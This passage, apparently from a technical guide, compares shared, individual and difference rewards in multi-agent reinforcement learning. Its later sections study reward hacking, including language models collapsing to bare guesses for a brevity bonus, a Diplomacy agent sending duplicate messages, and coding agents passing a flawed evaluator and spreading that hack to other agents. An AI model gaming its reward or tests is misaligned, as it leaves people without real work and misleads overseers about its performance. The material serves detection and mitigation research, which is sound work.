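where the second term is the score the team would have had without agent j. Because that term describes something that didn't happen, some researchers call D_j a counterfactual reward.

Suppose agent j switches from action x to action y while everyone else does the same as before. The second term leaves agent j out, so it doesn't change, and

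D_j(y) − D_j(x) = G(y) − G(x).

An agent that raises its difference reward by its own choice of action therefore raises the team's score by the same amount.

In an example with three agents and three targets, agents 1 and 2 both watch target X, agent 3 watches target Y, and nobody watches target Z. Then agent 2 moves to Z. Each agent's individual reward is the number of targets it sees.

| | Team score | Shared reward (agents 1, 2, 3) | Individual reward | Difference reward |
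|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| After the move | 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Agent 2 gains nothing by moving under the individual reward, although the team needs it to move. It gains 1 under both the shared reward and the difference reward. Agent 3 has no part in the move, and its difference reward stays the same while its shared reward rises. The difference reward still contains some noise, however, because agent 1 gains 1 without doing anything, as it is now the only agent watching X.

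Before the move, the three reward functions give totals of 6, 3 and 1 for the same behaviour. When the team's score can't be negative, each agent's difference reward equals the shared reward minus a number that is at least 0, so it can't exceed the shared reward. The shared reward therefore gives at least as high a cumulative reward in every such task, regardless of which of the two trains the better team.

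Difference rewards have limits too. In a one-step game, each agent's best reply is the same as under the shared reward, so the equilibria are the same, and a pair stuck at 7 in the climbing game would remain there. The guarantee also weakens over a longer episode, because teammates react to what an agent does. If agent j joins a teammate who is already watching a target and the teammate then leaves, the team's score stays at 1, but agent j's difference reward rises from 0 to 1.

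Difference rewards do not help much when agents can achieve nothing alone. In level-based foraging, a common test game, agents and food items have levels, and a group can collect an item only if its members' levels add up to at least the item's level. For example, two level-1 agents can together collect a level-2 item worth 1, which neither could collect alone, while a third agent wanders about.

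| Reward | Two agents collect the item (agents 1, 2, 3) | Total | Agent 1 waits at the item alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Individual (value split by level) | ½, ½, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Difference | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |

The individual and difference rewards both give the wanderer 0, which should make learning easier once the other two agents have found the item together. But all three rewards give 0 to an agent that arrives first and waits, so none of them guides the pair towards its first success. The difference reward also has a higher total than the individual reward here, whereas its total was lower in the target example before the move.

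### Tracking rogue drones

Valianti, Malialis and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Search and Track of Rogue Drones using Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, compared shared and difference rewards in a simulation much like the target example. Two rogue drones enter a square 50 metres wide from opposite sides and head for points near the centre. Two or four pursuers start in the middle, and each can detect a drone within 5 metres. The metric is the number of rogue drones in view, summed over 30 steps, so the maximum is 60. The shared reward at each step is the number in view, so its total over the 30 steps equals the metric, apart from discounting.

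Each pursuer learned separately by Q-learning over 100,000 episodes. The table gives means over 20 independent runs, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column shows the score of a planner that is given the rogue drones' routes in advance.

| Team | Shared reward | Difference reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pursuers | 30.28 (2.69) | 33.96 (2.27) | 46.67 |
| 4 pursuers | 37.55 (1.98) | 44.20 (0.86) | 46.65 |

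The teams trained directly on the metric scored worse on it, by 3.68 with two pursuers and 6.65 with four. This increase is consistent with teammates' actions adding noise, but two team sizes are too few to establish a trend. The planner's score is nearly the same for both team sizes, which suggests that two pursuers are enough when they know where to go. The extra two help mainly with searching, which requires them to spread out. Maps of the pursuers' movements show that those trained on the difference reward searched the area more effectively.

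The difference reward was easy to calculate here because the experimenters only had to recount the detections, leaving out one pursuer's. But in most physical tasks, removing an agent would change what happens next.

### Estimating what would have happened

Heuthe and colleagues faced that problem with microrobots, silica spheres 6 micrometres across that swim when a laser heats one side. In the first task, 30 to 35 robots had to rotate a rod 100 micrometres long, which is too heavy for one robot to move effectively. The robots' collective performance, P, is the angle the rod turns during one ten-second action. To find a robot's contribution, the experimenters simulated the same ten seconds without that robot.

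The simulation is crude, because colliding robots stick together in ways that are hard to model. The experimenters therefore corrected each simulated result by the ratio of the real performance to the simulated performance of the full swarm. After the correction, a robot's reward is proportional to

P × (1 − simulated performance without the robot / simulated performance of the full swarm).

If the real rod turned 2 degrees, and the simulation gives 2.5 degrees for the full swarm and 2.0 without the robot, the robot's contribution is 2 × (1 − 2.0/2.5) = 0.4 degrees. With this correction, the match between difference reward and team score is only approximate, because the ratio depends partly on the robot's own action. The estimate will also be unreliable when the simulated swarm barely moves the rod.

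Training still worked on the real robots, which began to push systematically against opposite ends of the rod after about 20 episodes. Heuthe and colleagues also report that counterfactual rewards led to faster training and better final performance than a shared reward. In simulation, they tried a hand-designed individual reward that rewarded each robot for the torque it exerted on the rod, but this produced a biased strategy and worse rotation. The designer of an individual reward has to guess which individual actions help the team, and can guess wrong. With counterfactual rewards, the experimenters could switch tasks by changing only the definition of P.

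In the second task, the robots had to bring the rod to a target position, and their reward had two parts. Each robot received its estimated contribution, mostly between 0 and 1 per action, and all of them received 500 when the rod arrived. Robots trained this way in simulation succeeded in over 90% of real trials. This success rate doesn't show how much each part of the reward mattered.

### Individual rewards in larger drone teams

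*Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (Li and Li, 2026) compares shared and individual rewards. Drones leave a base to carry out inspection tasks scattered over a grid, with as many drones as tasks. Each task takes one to five steps of work, and several drones can work on the same one. A mission succeeds if the drones finish every task within 600 steps and all have enough battery left to fly home. Each drone has its own Q-learning network.

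The experimenters varied the number of tasks from two to ten on a grid of 5 × 5 points. Success rates were similar under the two rewards and approached 100% as tasks became denser. The drones with individual rewards finished in fewer steps at every density. Their advantage was clearest with six and eight tasks and smaller with ten, perhaps because drones on a crowded grid encounter tasks so often that they can learn even from a noisy reward.

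On larger grids, the success rate stayed close to 100% with individual rewards. With the shared reward, it fell drastically, and the average mission length rose almost to the 600-step limit. Tasks occupied about 40% of the grid points at every size, so the team grew from 10 drones on the 5 × 5 grid to 15 on the 6 × 6, 20 on the 7 × 7 and 26 on the 8 × 8.

Li and Li attribute the collapse to credit assignment, which is plausible, but distances grew along with the team, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more teammates from that of longer flights. They also chose the exploration rate in tests of the individual reward and used it for both rewards, which may have put the shared reward at a disadvantage. They don't report the number of training runs or seeds, so readers can't judge how much of the difference is due to chance.

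The label "individual" can also mislead. The drones act one after another within each step, and each drone's reward is the amount by which its own action reduces the team's remaining work. If two drones try to do the last unit of a task, only the one that acts first gets credit. These rewards add up exactly to the team's progress. If all tasks are finished and every drone can get home, each drone also gets a final bonus that depends on its remaining battery. This reward therefore has a lot in common with a difference reward, and its success is weak evidence for rewarding agents purely for looking after themselves.

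### When agents need each other's information

*s³* (Jha, Faria et al., 2026) compared the same two schemes on groups of four language-model agents. In one task, the agents explore identical copies of a maze with 27 dead ends, one of which is the exit, and the group succeeds when any agent reaches it. In the other, each agent holds a private number, and the group succeeds if any agent submits all four in order. The agents can message each other in both tasks. The shared scheme rewards every agent when the group succeeds, while the individual scheme rewards only agents that reach the exit or submit a correct list themselves. Both schemes deduct up to a quarter for the amount of text generated.

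| Task and reward | Success on new problems | Success late in training | Average reward late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration, shared | 89.6% | 89.4% | 0.793 |
| Exploration, individual | 90.6% | 89.3% | 0.198 |
| Combining numbers, shared | 93.2% | 93.3% | 0.926 |
| Combining numbers, individual | 12.5% | 8.5% | 0.018 |

In exploration, the average shared reward is four times the individual one, although the groups succeed equally often. This is because the shared reward goes to all four agents after each success, while the individual reward goes only to the agent that finds the exit.

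In the number task, the shared reward really is better because the individual reward gives agents no incentive to send their numbers. Sending a number helps only an agent's teammates. During training with the individual reward, more and more agents waited to read the others' messages first, and many ended up never sending their own. Under the shared reward, about 80% of groups settled on one broadcast per agent. This problem doesn't arise in the maze, because an agent loses little by reporting a dead end, and the others' reports help it find the exit.

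Communication mattered more than payment in the maze. Groups with a shared reward and no messages found the exit in only 70.3% of trials.

Jha and colleagues measured success rates on 32 new problems, each attempted under six random seeds, but trained each condition only once. Another training run could easily reverse the one-point difference in exploration, but is much less likely to reverse a gap of 81 points.

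### A fully shared reward can fall short of its own maximum

In the number task, agents fail because they have too little interest in one another's success. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2023) found that agents with completely common interests can also do worse than agents with mixed interests. The paper used Cleanup, a game with six agents, an orchard and a river. Agents earn 1 for each apple they pick and nothing for cleaning the river, but apples grow only if someone cleans it.

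The experimenters divided the agents into three pairs. An agent's "credo" is a set of three weights that add up to 1, and its reward is

ψ × (its own reward) + φ × (its pair's average) + ω × (the average of all six).

Every agent in a run had the same weights. Because each part is an average, these weights only redistribute reward among the six agents, without changing their average reward. Cumulative reward is therefore a fair metric here. The results are averages over eight seeds, from the last quarter of training.

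| Weights (self, pair, everyone) | Average reward per agent per episode |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 230.3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 249.8 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 299.4 |
| 0.2, 0, 0.8 | 305.5 |

Agents trained on purely individual rewards did worst of all the combinations tested. Agents trained on the fully shared reward also scored about 25% below those trained on the best mixture. The maximum of the shared reward is by definition the highest group reward that any six agents can reach, so the agents trained on it had failed to find that maximum.

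In a typical run with full sharing, four agents cleaned and only two picked apples. With a weight of 0.2 on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked. The reward per apple may explain the difference. Under full sharing, an agent receives 1/6, or 0.17, for every apple, whoever picks it. With the mixture, it receives 0.2 + 0.8/6 = 0.33 for an apple it picks itself and 0.13 for anyone else's. A cleaner that tries picking will notice the benefit sooner, while the 0.13 still gives the remaining cleaners a reason to clean. Radke and colleagues hypothesize that credit assignment explains the result, but they didn't test this separately. Their description of which agents cleaned and which picked also comes from one representative run per setting. In the run with the best mixture, four agents picked about 600 apples each, or about 400 per agent across all six, so that run was probably better than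 most.

An earlier study by the same group, *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), found a similar result. Six Cleanup agents earned more reward when they shared it only within teams of either two or three than when all six shared it or none did.

Full sharing does not have this disadvantage in simpler games. The same study put 30 agents through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its partner's by a fixed benefit. When that benefit was 5 or 10, sharing within teams earned about as much as full sharing. Agents in this game only choose between cooperating and defecting, whereas in Cleanup the group must also settle who does which job, and a reward that is identical for everyone gives little guidance about that.

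The prisoner's dilemma results also warn against predicting behaviour from incentives alone. If an agent meets a teammate with probability ν, cooperating costs c and the benefit is b, then sharing within teams makes cooperation worthwhile when

ν(b − c)/2 − (1 − ν)c ≥ 0, which means ν ≥ 2c/(b + c).

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for cooperation is 1/3. With five teams, an agent met a teammate only a fifth of the time, so by this calculation it should have defected. The agents learned to cooperate anyway, even with members of other teams, in experiments that were repeated five times.

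### What decides the winner

The choice of reward depends most on whether agents can succeed alone. The individual reward didn't hurt maze explorers, which can succeed alone, but it severely hurt the performance of agents that need a number from a teammate. A designer can check for this problem before training by listing the actions the task requires and working out what an agent earns for each. Sending a number and cleaning a river both earn 0 under a purely individual reward, so agents will probably learn to avoid them.

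If the individual reward passes that check, team size becomes more important. The shared reward did about as well as the individual one for four maze explorers and for up to ten drones on a small grid, at least in success rate, but it failed with 26 drones on a large grid. No team size guarantees that a shared reward will work, since it did worst in Balch's foraging experiments, where teams had at most eight robots.

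How much team size matters depends on the learning algorithm. The drones in both studies learned separately, and separate learners are fully exposed to the noise in a shared reward. Algorithms such as QMIX divide the credit for a shared reward internally. Jha and colleagues use a simpler method that compares eight groups attempting the same problem and reinforces everything the more successful groups did. This keeps the problem's difficulty from affecting the signal, but an agent that did nothing useful in a successful group still gets credit.

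In the number task, agents trained to copy the behaviour of successful groups succeeded in 34.9% of trials, compared with 93.2% for agents trained with the shared reward. Both methods used the same number of attempts and used the group's success to evaluate behaviour, so the difference comes from how the agents learned.

There is a good case for starting with a shared reward when the team is small. The designer doesn't have to model what would have happened without each agent or guess which individual actions are useful, and no agent's interest conflicts with the team's. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, it was the only one of the two schemes that worked on both tasks, which matters if the designer doesn't know in advance how much the agents will depend on one another. If a team trained on a shared reward does badly, a difference reward keeps the same goal and reduces the noise, provided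 the designer can estimate the counterfactual. If that is impossible, the Cleanup results suggest trying a small weight on each agent's own reward.

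## Checking for reward hacking

A learner that is good at finding rewarding behaviour is also good at finding flaws in the reward. Suppose two robots have to carry objects to a bin. The designer gives the pair 5 points for each delivery and, to encourage progress, 1 point whenever a robot picks up an object that it wasn't the last to hold. A pair that delivers six objects earns 6 × (1 + 5) = 36 points, but a pair that hands one object back and forth for 40 pickups earns 40 points without delivering anything.

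This is reward hacking. The proxy is the reward that agents train on, and the true reward is a reward function that captures the designer's goal exactly. Here the true reward could be 1 per delivery. Designers of real tasks rarely have the full true reward, so they check for hacking with a task metric.

### Why almost any proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

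J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then improves one return and worsens the other. A switch that improves one return and leaves the other unchanged doesn't count as hacking, so being unhackable looks like a weaker requirement than ranking all policies the same way.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a separate reward for each room.

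| True reward (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Choice that the two rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | no | none |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | yes | attic alone, or bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | no | none |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | yes | attic and bedroom, or kitchen alone |

The robot in the table either cleans a room or doesn't. If it can also act at random, the first row becomes hackable. Switching from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

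Randomness makes such a difference because return is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Write F(s, a) for the expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where the sum runs over all states and actions. If a change of policy alters the visit counts by Δ(s, a), the two returns change by Σ R₁Δ and Σ R₂Δ. Some choice of Δ makes one sum positive and the other negative unless R₂ is a positive multiple of R₁, setting aside differences such as potential-based shaping that shift every policy's return equally. For the cleaning robot, such a change is to clean the attic 10 percentage points more often and the kitchen 20 points less often. The proxy return rises by 0.1 and the true return falls by 0.1.

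The robot can make that change if it cleans each room half the time. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues generalises this. It assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards that depend only on the current step, and a set of policies that contains an open region, where any small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Unhackability is a weaker requirement than ranking all policies the same way, but two reward functions that are unhackable on such a set must also rank all its policies the same way, unless one of them gives every policy the same return.

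Discarding bad policies doesn't help, because the theorem also covers the set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best. It also covers the set of nearly deterministic policies.

The theorem doesn't apply to sets of policies without an open region. For any reward function and any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, there is a second, non-constant reward function that is unhackable with the first and ranks the policies differently. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form such a set, which is why the cleaning robot's first proxy was safe at the start. For infinite sets without an open region, such a second reward function may or may not exist. The policies a neural network can represent often form one of these infinite sets, because a network with fewer weights than action probabilities can't adjust each probability separately.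 Many modern agents therefore fall outside the theorem, but that gives no reason to think their rewards are safe.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, because a pair counts as hackable even if the reversal involves behaviour that no training run would find. For example, it hardly matters if a dishwashing reward undervalues a solution to climate change, because an agent learning to wash dishes won't find one. They also note that hackability doesn't guarantee hacking. In an earlier experimental study they cite, Pan and colleagues found that optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings.

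### From one agent to a team

The theorem concerns a single agent, but it carries over to many teams. If every agent observes the state and the policies of all agents except one are fixed, the partners' actions become part of how the environment responds, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Suppose the theorem shows that this agent has two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. Combining each policy with the same partners gives two joint policies with the same reversal, so the proxy and true reward are also a hackable pair for the team.

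Testing the agents one at a time is still not enough. A robot can't keep an object circulating if its partner delivers everything it picks up, so testing each robot with well-behaved partners would miss the scheme in the opening example.

The argument fails when an agent sees only part of the state. The agent must then act the same way in states that look alike, so the policies it can follow contain no open region. For example, suppose a robot receives a fragile or a sturdy parcel with equal probability and can carry it or throw it. The task metric is the share of parcels it carries. The proxy gives 3 for carrying a fragile parcel, 1 for throwing a sturdy one and 0 otherwise.

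| Behaviour | Proxy | Task metric |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | 1.5 | 1 |
| Carry fragile parcels, throw sturdy ones | 2 | 0.5 |
| Carry with probability p, whatever the parcel | 0.5 + p | p |

A robot can hack this proxy if it can tell the parcels apart. Otherwise, it is limited to the last row, where the proxy and the metric rise together. Hacking would become possible again if a teammate recognised sturdy parcels and sent the robot a signal, so better sensors or a new communication channel can make a previously safe reward hackable.

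The theorem still applies if the agent remembers everything it has seen and done, episodes have a maximum length, and there are finitely many observations. We can then treat each possible history as a state, so the agent faces an ordinary decision process and the theorem covers the policies it can actually carry out.

### Hacking relative to a base policy

In practice almost every proxy fails the unhackability test, so the test can't separate good proxies from bad ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It calls a reward an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions the base policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

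Their main example is a traffic simulation in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is minus the total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In normal traffic, a higher average speed means a shorter total commute time. After being trained to maximize average speed, the autonomous cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true return fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380.

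The two definitions often disagree.

| Case | Skalse and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The training reward is the true reward with its sign reversed | Hackable | Not a proxy, because the correlation is −1 |
| The proxy return keeps rising while success goes from 50% (the base policy) to 80% and back to 60% | Hackable, because of the fall from 80% to 60% | No hacking, because 60% is above 50% |
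| Cars block the on-ramp to raise average speed | Hackable | Hacking |
| Learning fails, and both returns end below the base policy's | No reversal between these two policies | Hacking, if one applies the threshold literally |

The last row is a reason to check the proxy return as well as the task metric when comparing reward functions. A team that does badly on both has probably just failed to learn.

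A high correlation doesn't rule out hacking. In the earlier example, a team earned 1 per step by staying away from its goal. That flawed reward still has a correlation of 0.98 with the original when both are measured over the steps of a team that heads straight for the goal. EPIC has the same weakness when its coverage is poor.

The choice of base policy also matters, since a weak one is easy to outperform. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes a different reference point, the value obtained if nobody deploys an agent. Performance below that value is detrimental, while performance above it may be only suboptimal. Detrimental performance must cross a further threshold to count as catastrophic, since a robot that knocks over a vase is detrimental but hardly catastrophic. The no-agent reference point is worth including in any comparison of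 two teams, because even the better team can produce a worse outcome than deploying neither.

### How much a correlation guarantees

Rescale both rewards so that under the base policy each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One can then write

true reward = r × proxy + √(1 − r²) × Q,

where Q is the part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't capture. Under the base policy, Q also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let g be the trained policy's average proxy reward on this scale. Its average true reward is r × g plus √(1 − r²) times its average Q. The designer knows g but not Q, which could be very low in exactly the situations that the trained policy seeks out.

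Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst case:

gain in true reward ≥ r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

χ² measures how far the trained policy's visits have moved from the base policy's. It is the ratio of the trained policy's visit frequency to the base policy's for each state and action, averaged over the trained policy's visits, minus 1. For the same rise in the proxy, the guaranteed gain shrinks as χ² grows. With r = 0.8 and g = 2, it is 1.0 when χ² is 5, 0.4 when χ² is 8, and −0.2 when χ² is 13.

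Laidlaw and colleagues had proved a slightly looser bound, but both bounds guarantee an improvement under the same condition, g > √((1 − r²)χ²). Suppose a trained team spends half its time in a situation that took up 1% of the base policy's time, and otherwise behaves as before. Then χ² is about 24, and with r = 0.8 the proxy has to rise by nearly 3 standard deviations before either bound guarantees an improvement. If the base policy never visited the situation, neither bound guarantees an improvement, however much the proxy rises.

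Laidlaw and colleagues turned their bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return. The table gives the median true return over five training runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
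| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all three environments, though in the pandemic task it recovered little of the available improvement. The results somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit because they use the penalty strength that gave the best true return. A designer could choose the strength this way only with a reliable task metric.

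Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, r. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those trained with the penalty method and remained competitive on the actual true reward. But the designer has to assume a value for r, and there is no principled way to choose it. They tried several values and chose ones from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the environment. They also excluded from the evaluation any episode that reached situations the base policy never visited, and separately reported how common those situations were. The exclusion is reasonable given the mathematics, but hacking seems most likely in those episodes.

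### Rewards with several parts

Team rewards usually sum several terms, such as distances and collisions in Simple Spread. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that summing the terms can itself cause hacking, even when every term measures something worthwhile.

In their model, an agent can earn a reward of 1 for the main task and 1 for a side goal such as brevity. One action pursues the side goal, always earning the side reward and earning the main one 10% of the time. A second action pursues the main task, earning the main reward 91% of the time and the side reward 10% of the time. A third earns nothing. The first two actions earn average totals of 1.10 and 1.01, so training on the sum of the rewards favours the side goal. If the designer really values the main task at 0.9 and the side goal at 0.1, the first action is worth 0.19 and the second 0.83.

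The side goal wins because it is easier to achieve reliably. Li and colleagues prove that this happens from any starting point, as long as the main task is less certain to succeed and the two goals aren't always achieved together. The result holds for any rule for combining the two rewards that treats them alike and gives credit for achieving one of the goals. The proof covers the average updates of GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

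They then trained language models on mathematics problems with a bonus for answers under 200 tokens (word fragments), or a bonus for negative answers, which imitates a faulty grader. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Training reward | Solved within 4 attempts, brevity bonus | Average length in tokens | Solved within 4 attempts, negative-answer bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 7.6% | 497 | 7.6% |
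| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 63.4% |
| Correctness and bonus, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 | 4.1% |
| Correctness 0.9, bonus 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 | 61.6% |
| Bonus only for correct answers | 58.1% | 175 | 63.2% |

With the brevity bonus, the model learned to give a bare guess. A small weight on the bonus prevented this collapse in one column but not the other, and on a smaller model it failed in both. Giving the bonus only for correct answers worked far better. Jha and colleagues already do this for groups of language models, which get a higher reward for using less text only if they succeed. To use this method, the designer must know which goal comes first or find out with short trial runs. Li and colleagues choose the goal that changes the model least when it is trained on that goal alone, but this may not be the right one.

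The experiments trained one model at a time, but something similar happened in a multi-agent game. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. The reward included 1 for each supply centre gained, minus 1 for each one lost, and 0.02 for each message sent during movement phases, whatever it contained. Fifty messages therefore added as much reward as gaining a centre, and the agent learned to send duplicates.

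Yan and colleagues found the duplicates by passing game transcripts through a separate language model and looking for features of its internal activity that changed during training. A keyword search confirmed the pattern. They also noticed duplicate diary entries while reading the transcripts, although these earned no reward. The habit had apparently spread to a similar action, so an audit that checks only rewarded actions could miss some of the duplication.

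This is good evidence that a small bonus can produce pointless behaviour, but weak evidence that it made the agent play worse. Yan and colleagues studied one game and two training runs. The duplicates came from the run in which performance improved, so they wouldn't count as hacking under the base-policy definition.

### Hacks that pass between agents

In a team, an agent can learn a hack from another agent. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026) trained some coding agents with an automatic evaluator that could pass programs that didn't solve the task. They then let those agents share code, plans or memory with agents that hadn't had this training. Some of the other agents adopted the hack, and in some chains of agents it persisted after the agent that introduced it had left. Depending on the model, the hack appeared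 in anywhere from almost none to most of the submissions.

Code review reduced the number of hacked programs that the system delivered, although separate reviewers sometimes also rejected genuine solutions. To detect hacking, Hu and colleagues ran every program through a stricter evaluator that they never used for training. They counted a program as a hack only if it passed the training evaluator, failed the stricter one and contained a known trick. They required the trick because a stricter evaluator can also fail genuine solutions.

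Anyone comparing two reward functions should therefore keep the two teams' shared memories and code separate. Otherwise a hack that one reward encouraged can turn up in the other team's results.

### When the task metric is hackable too

All of these checks need a task metric that is harder to exploit than the reward, and many benchmark scores are just as easy to exploit or easier. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduces BIRD, a benchmark for systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it and revises the function. The benchmark scores most policies with a reference reward that is withheld from the language model when it writes its own. Two of the researchers watched recordings of the trained policies and rated whether each completed the task and whether it did so naturally.

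The raters' completion ratings correlated with the benchmark score at 0.78 on robot-arm tasks (Meta-World), 0.57 on the Gym MuJoCo control tasks, 0.36 on assistive-care tasks (Assistax) and 0.26 on humanoid robots (HumanoidBench). Of 67 learned policies, 9 scored above 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Two hand-written policies scored about as well on walking and crawling tasks by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the flaw is in the reference reward, not only in the training.

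These numbers are preliminary because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The correlations may also be low because video limits what raters can judge. One policy scored well at scratching a patient's itch while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain, but a viewer can't judge force by eye. A designer who wants the robot to walk can't rely on the score, though an odd gait isn't a failure if the robot only has to move forward.

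### Looking for hacking in a training run

The simplest check is to measure the task metric at regular checkpoints and plot it on the same time axis as the training return. Hacking often begins late in training. In one run of Li and colleagues' model, for example, the true reward first rises as the agent stops taking the action that earns nothing, then falls as the agent increasingly pursues the side goal.

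| Training return | Task metric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | The reward is guiding the team well so far |
| rises | falls | Hacking |
| falls | falls | Unstable learning |
| stays flat | stays flat | The learner isn't finding rewarded behaviour |

Return is still useful within a single run. BIRD tested 30 design choices for automated reward design and found only four that clearly helped. One was keeping the checkpoint with the highest return under its own training reward. This is a sensible default until return and task performance diverge.

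*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) automates several checks of this kind. Its system flags an episode if the ratio of proxy to true reward departs from its usual value, if the correlation between the two drops sharply within a short window, if the sequence of actions is unusual, or if the score is an extreme outlier. On 2,156 episodes labelled by three experts, 78.4% of the flagged episodes were hacks, and the system caught 81.7% of all hacks. The thresholds were set using the same episodes, and all the agents trained alone, so the system will probably be less accurate on new episodes with multiple agents. Where hacking is rarer, more of the flags will be false alarms. Such a system can be used to select episodes for review, but a person should decide whether each one is a hack.

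The episodes with the highest returns are always worth watching. If 2% of episodes contain a hack, a random sample of 20 has only a 33% chance of including one. If the hack produces high returns, the top 20 episodes out of 1,000 may all contain it. A random sample is still worth watching, because some hacks produce ordinary returns. The recordings should include data that the video can't show, such as forces, speeds or the contents of messages.

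Many hacks collect a small reward over and over. Splitting each team's return into its terms and counting the events behind each one can reveal them. In the opening example, the pair that makes deliveries earns 6 of its 36 points from pickups, with one pickup per delivery. The other pair earns all 40 of its points from 40 pickups and makes no deliveries. One remedy is to reward pickups through potential-based shaping, so that putting an object down loses about as many points as picking it up gained, and repeating the cycle no longer gives a net gain.

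If these checks show that some episodes recorded as successes were hacks, researchers should report the results twice, once counting the hacked episodes as failures and once excluding them. They must use the same rule to identify hacks for both teams. In this example, each team plays 100 episodes.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine successes | 60 | 70 |
| Hacks recorded as successes | 20 | 0 |
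| Failures | 20 | 30 |
| Success rate as recorded | 80% | 70% |
| Success rate with hacks excluded | 75% | 70% |
| Success rate with hacks counted as failures | 60% | 70% |

Team B is the better choice for a user who needs the task done, because it succeeds in 70 episodes out of 100 and team A succeeds in 60. Excluding the hacks puts team A ahead because it removes 20 episodes in which the team didn't do the task. Those may well have been the hardest episodes, if the team hacks mainly when doing the task properly is unlikely to earn a reward. Team A's success rate without the hacks is still a useful estimate of how well it might do if the designer closed the loophole, but only a new training run can show whether it would do that well.

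## Running and reporting the comparison

To compare reward functions fairly, researchers have to make most decisions before training starts, including the task metrics, the list of tasks, the number of training runs and the rule for picking a winner. If they make these choices after seeing the results, they can keep adjusting them until their preferred reward function wins.

### Fixing the task metrics

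The success rate needs an exact definition, such as Simple Spread's optional success condition, which requires every landmark to have an agent within 0.1 of it. The average number of landmarks covered is also useful because it can distinguish between two teams that never cover all three. Time to finish needs a rule for episodes the team doesn't finish, and the simplest is to use the time limit as the finish time.

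The spread of work across agents also matters, since a team in which one robot does everything stops when that robot breaks. Urgun and Gungor use a measure of imbalance that suits this purpose. For n agents with amounts S₁ to Sₙ, it is

Δ = Σ |Sᵢ − Sⱼ| / ((n − 1) × Σ |Sₘ|),

where the upper sum runs over all pairs of agents. Δ is 0 if all agents have the same amount and 1 if one agent has everything. Urgun and Gungor compute it from the extra rewards that each agent collects, so their version depends on the reward function. Computed from deliveries, it becomes a task metric. Two cooks who deliver nine dishes and one dish have an imbalance of 8/10, or 0.8.

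The researcher should also name one main metric, because metrics can disagree. When Wilhelm and Kao compared ways of dividing a training budget, answer accuracy was often highest in the setting with the most policy updates. But a separate model that judged reasoning quality rated a middle setting best for all three reward systems it assessed.

Return under the training reward shouldn't be the main metric, even where that is customary. Papoudakis and colleagues preferred returns to win rates as the metric for their StarCraft battles because the algorithms are trained to maximize returns, but they noted that higher returns didn't always come with higher win rates. When teams are trained with different reward functions, only their win rates are directly comparable.

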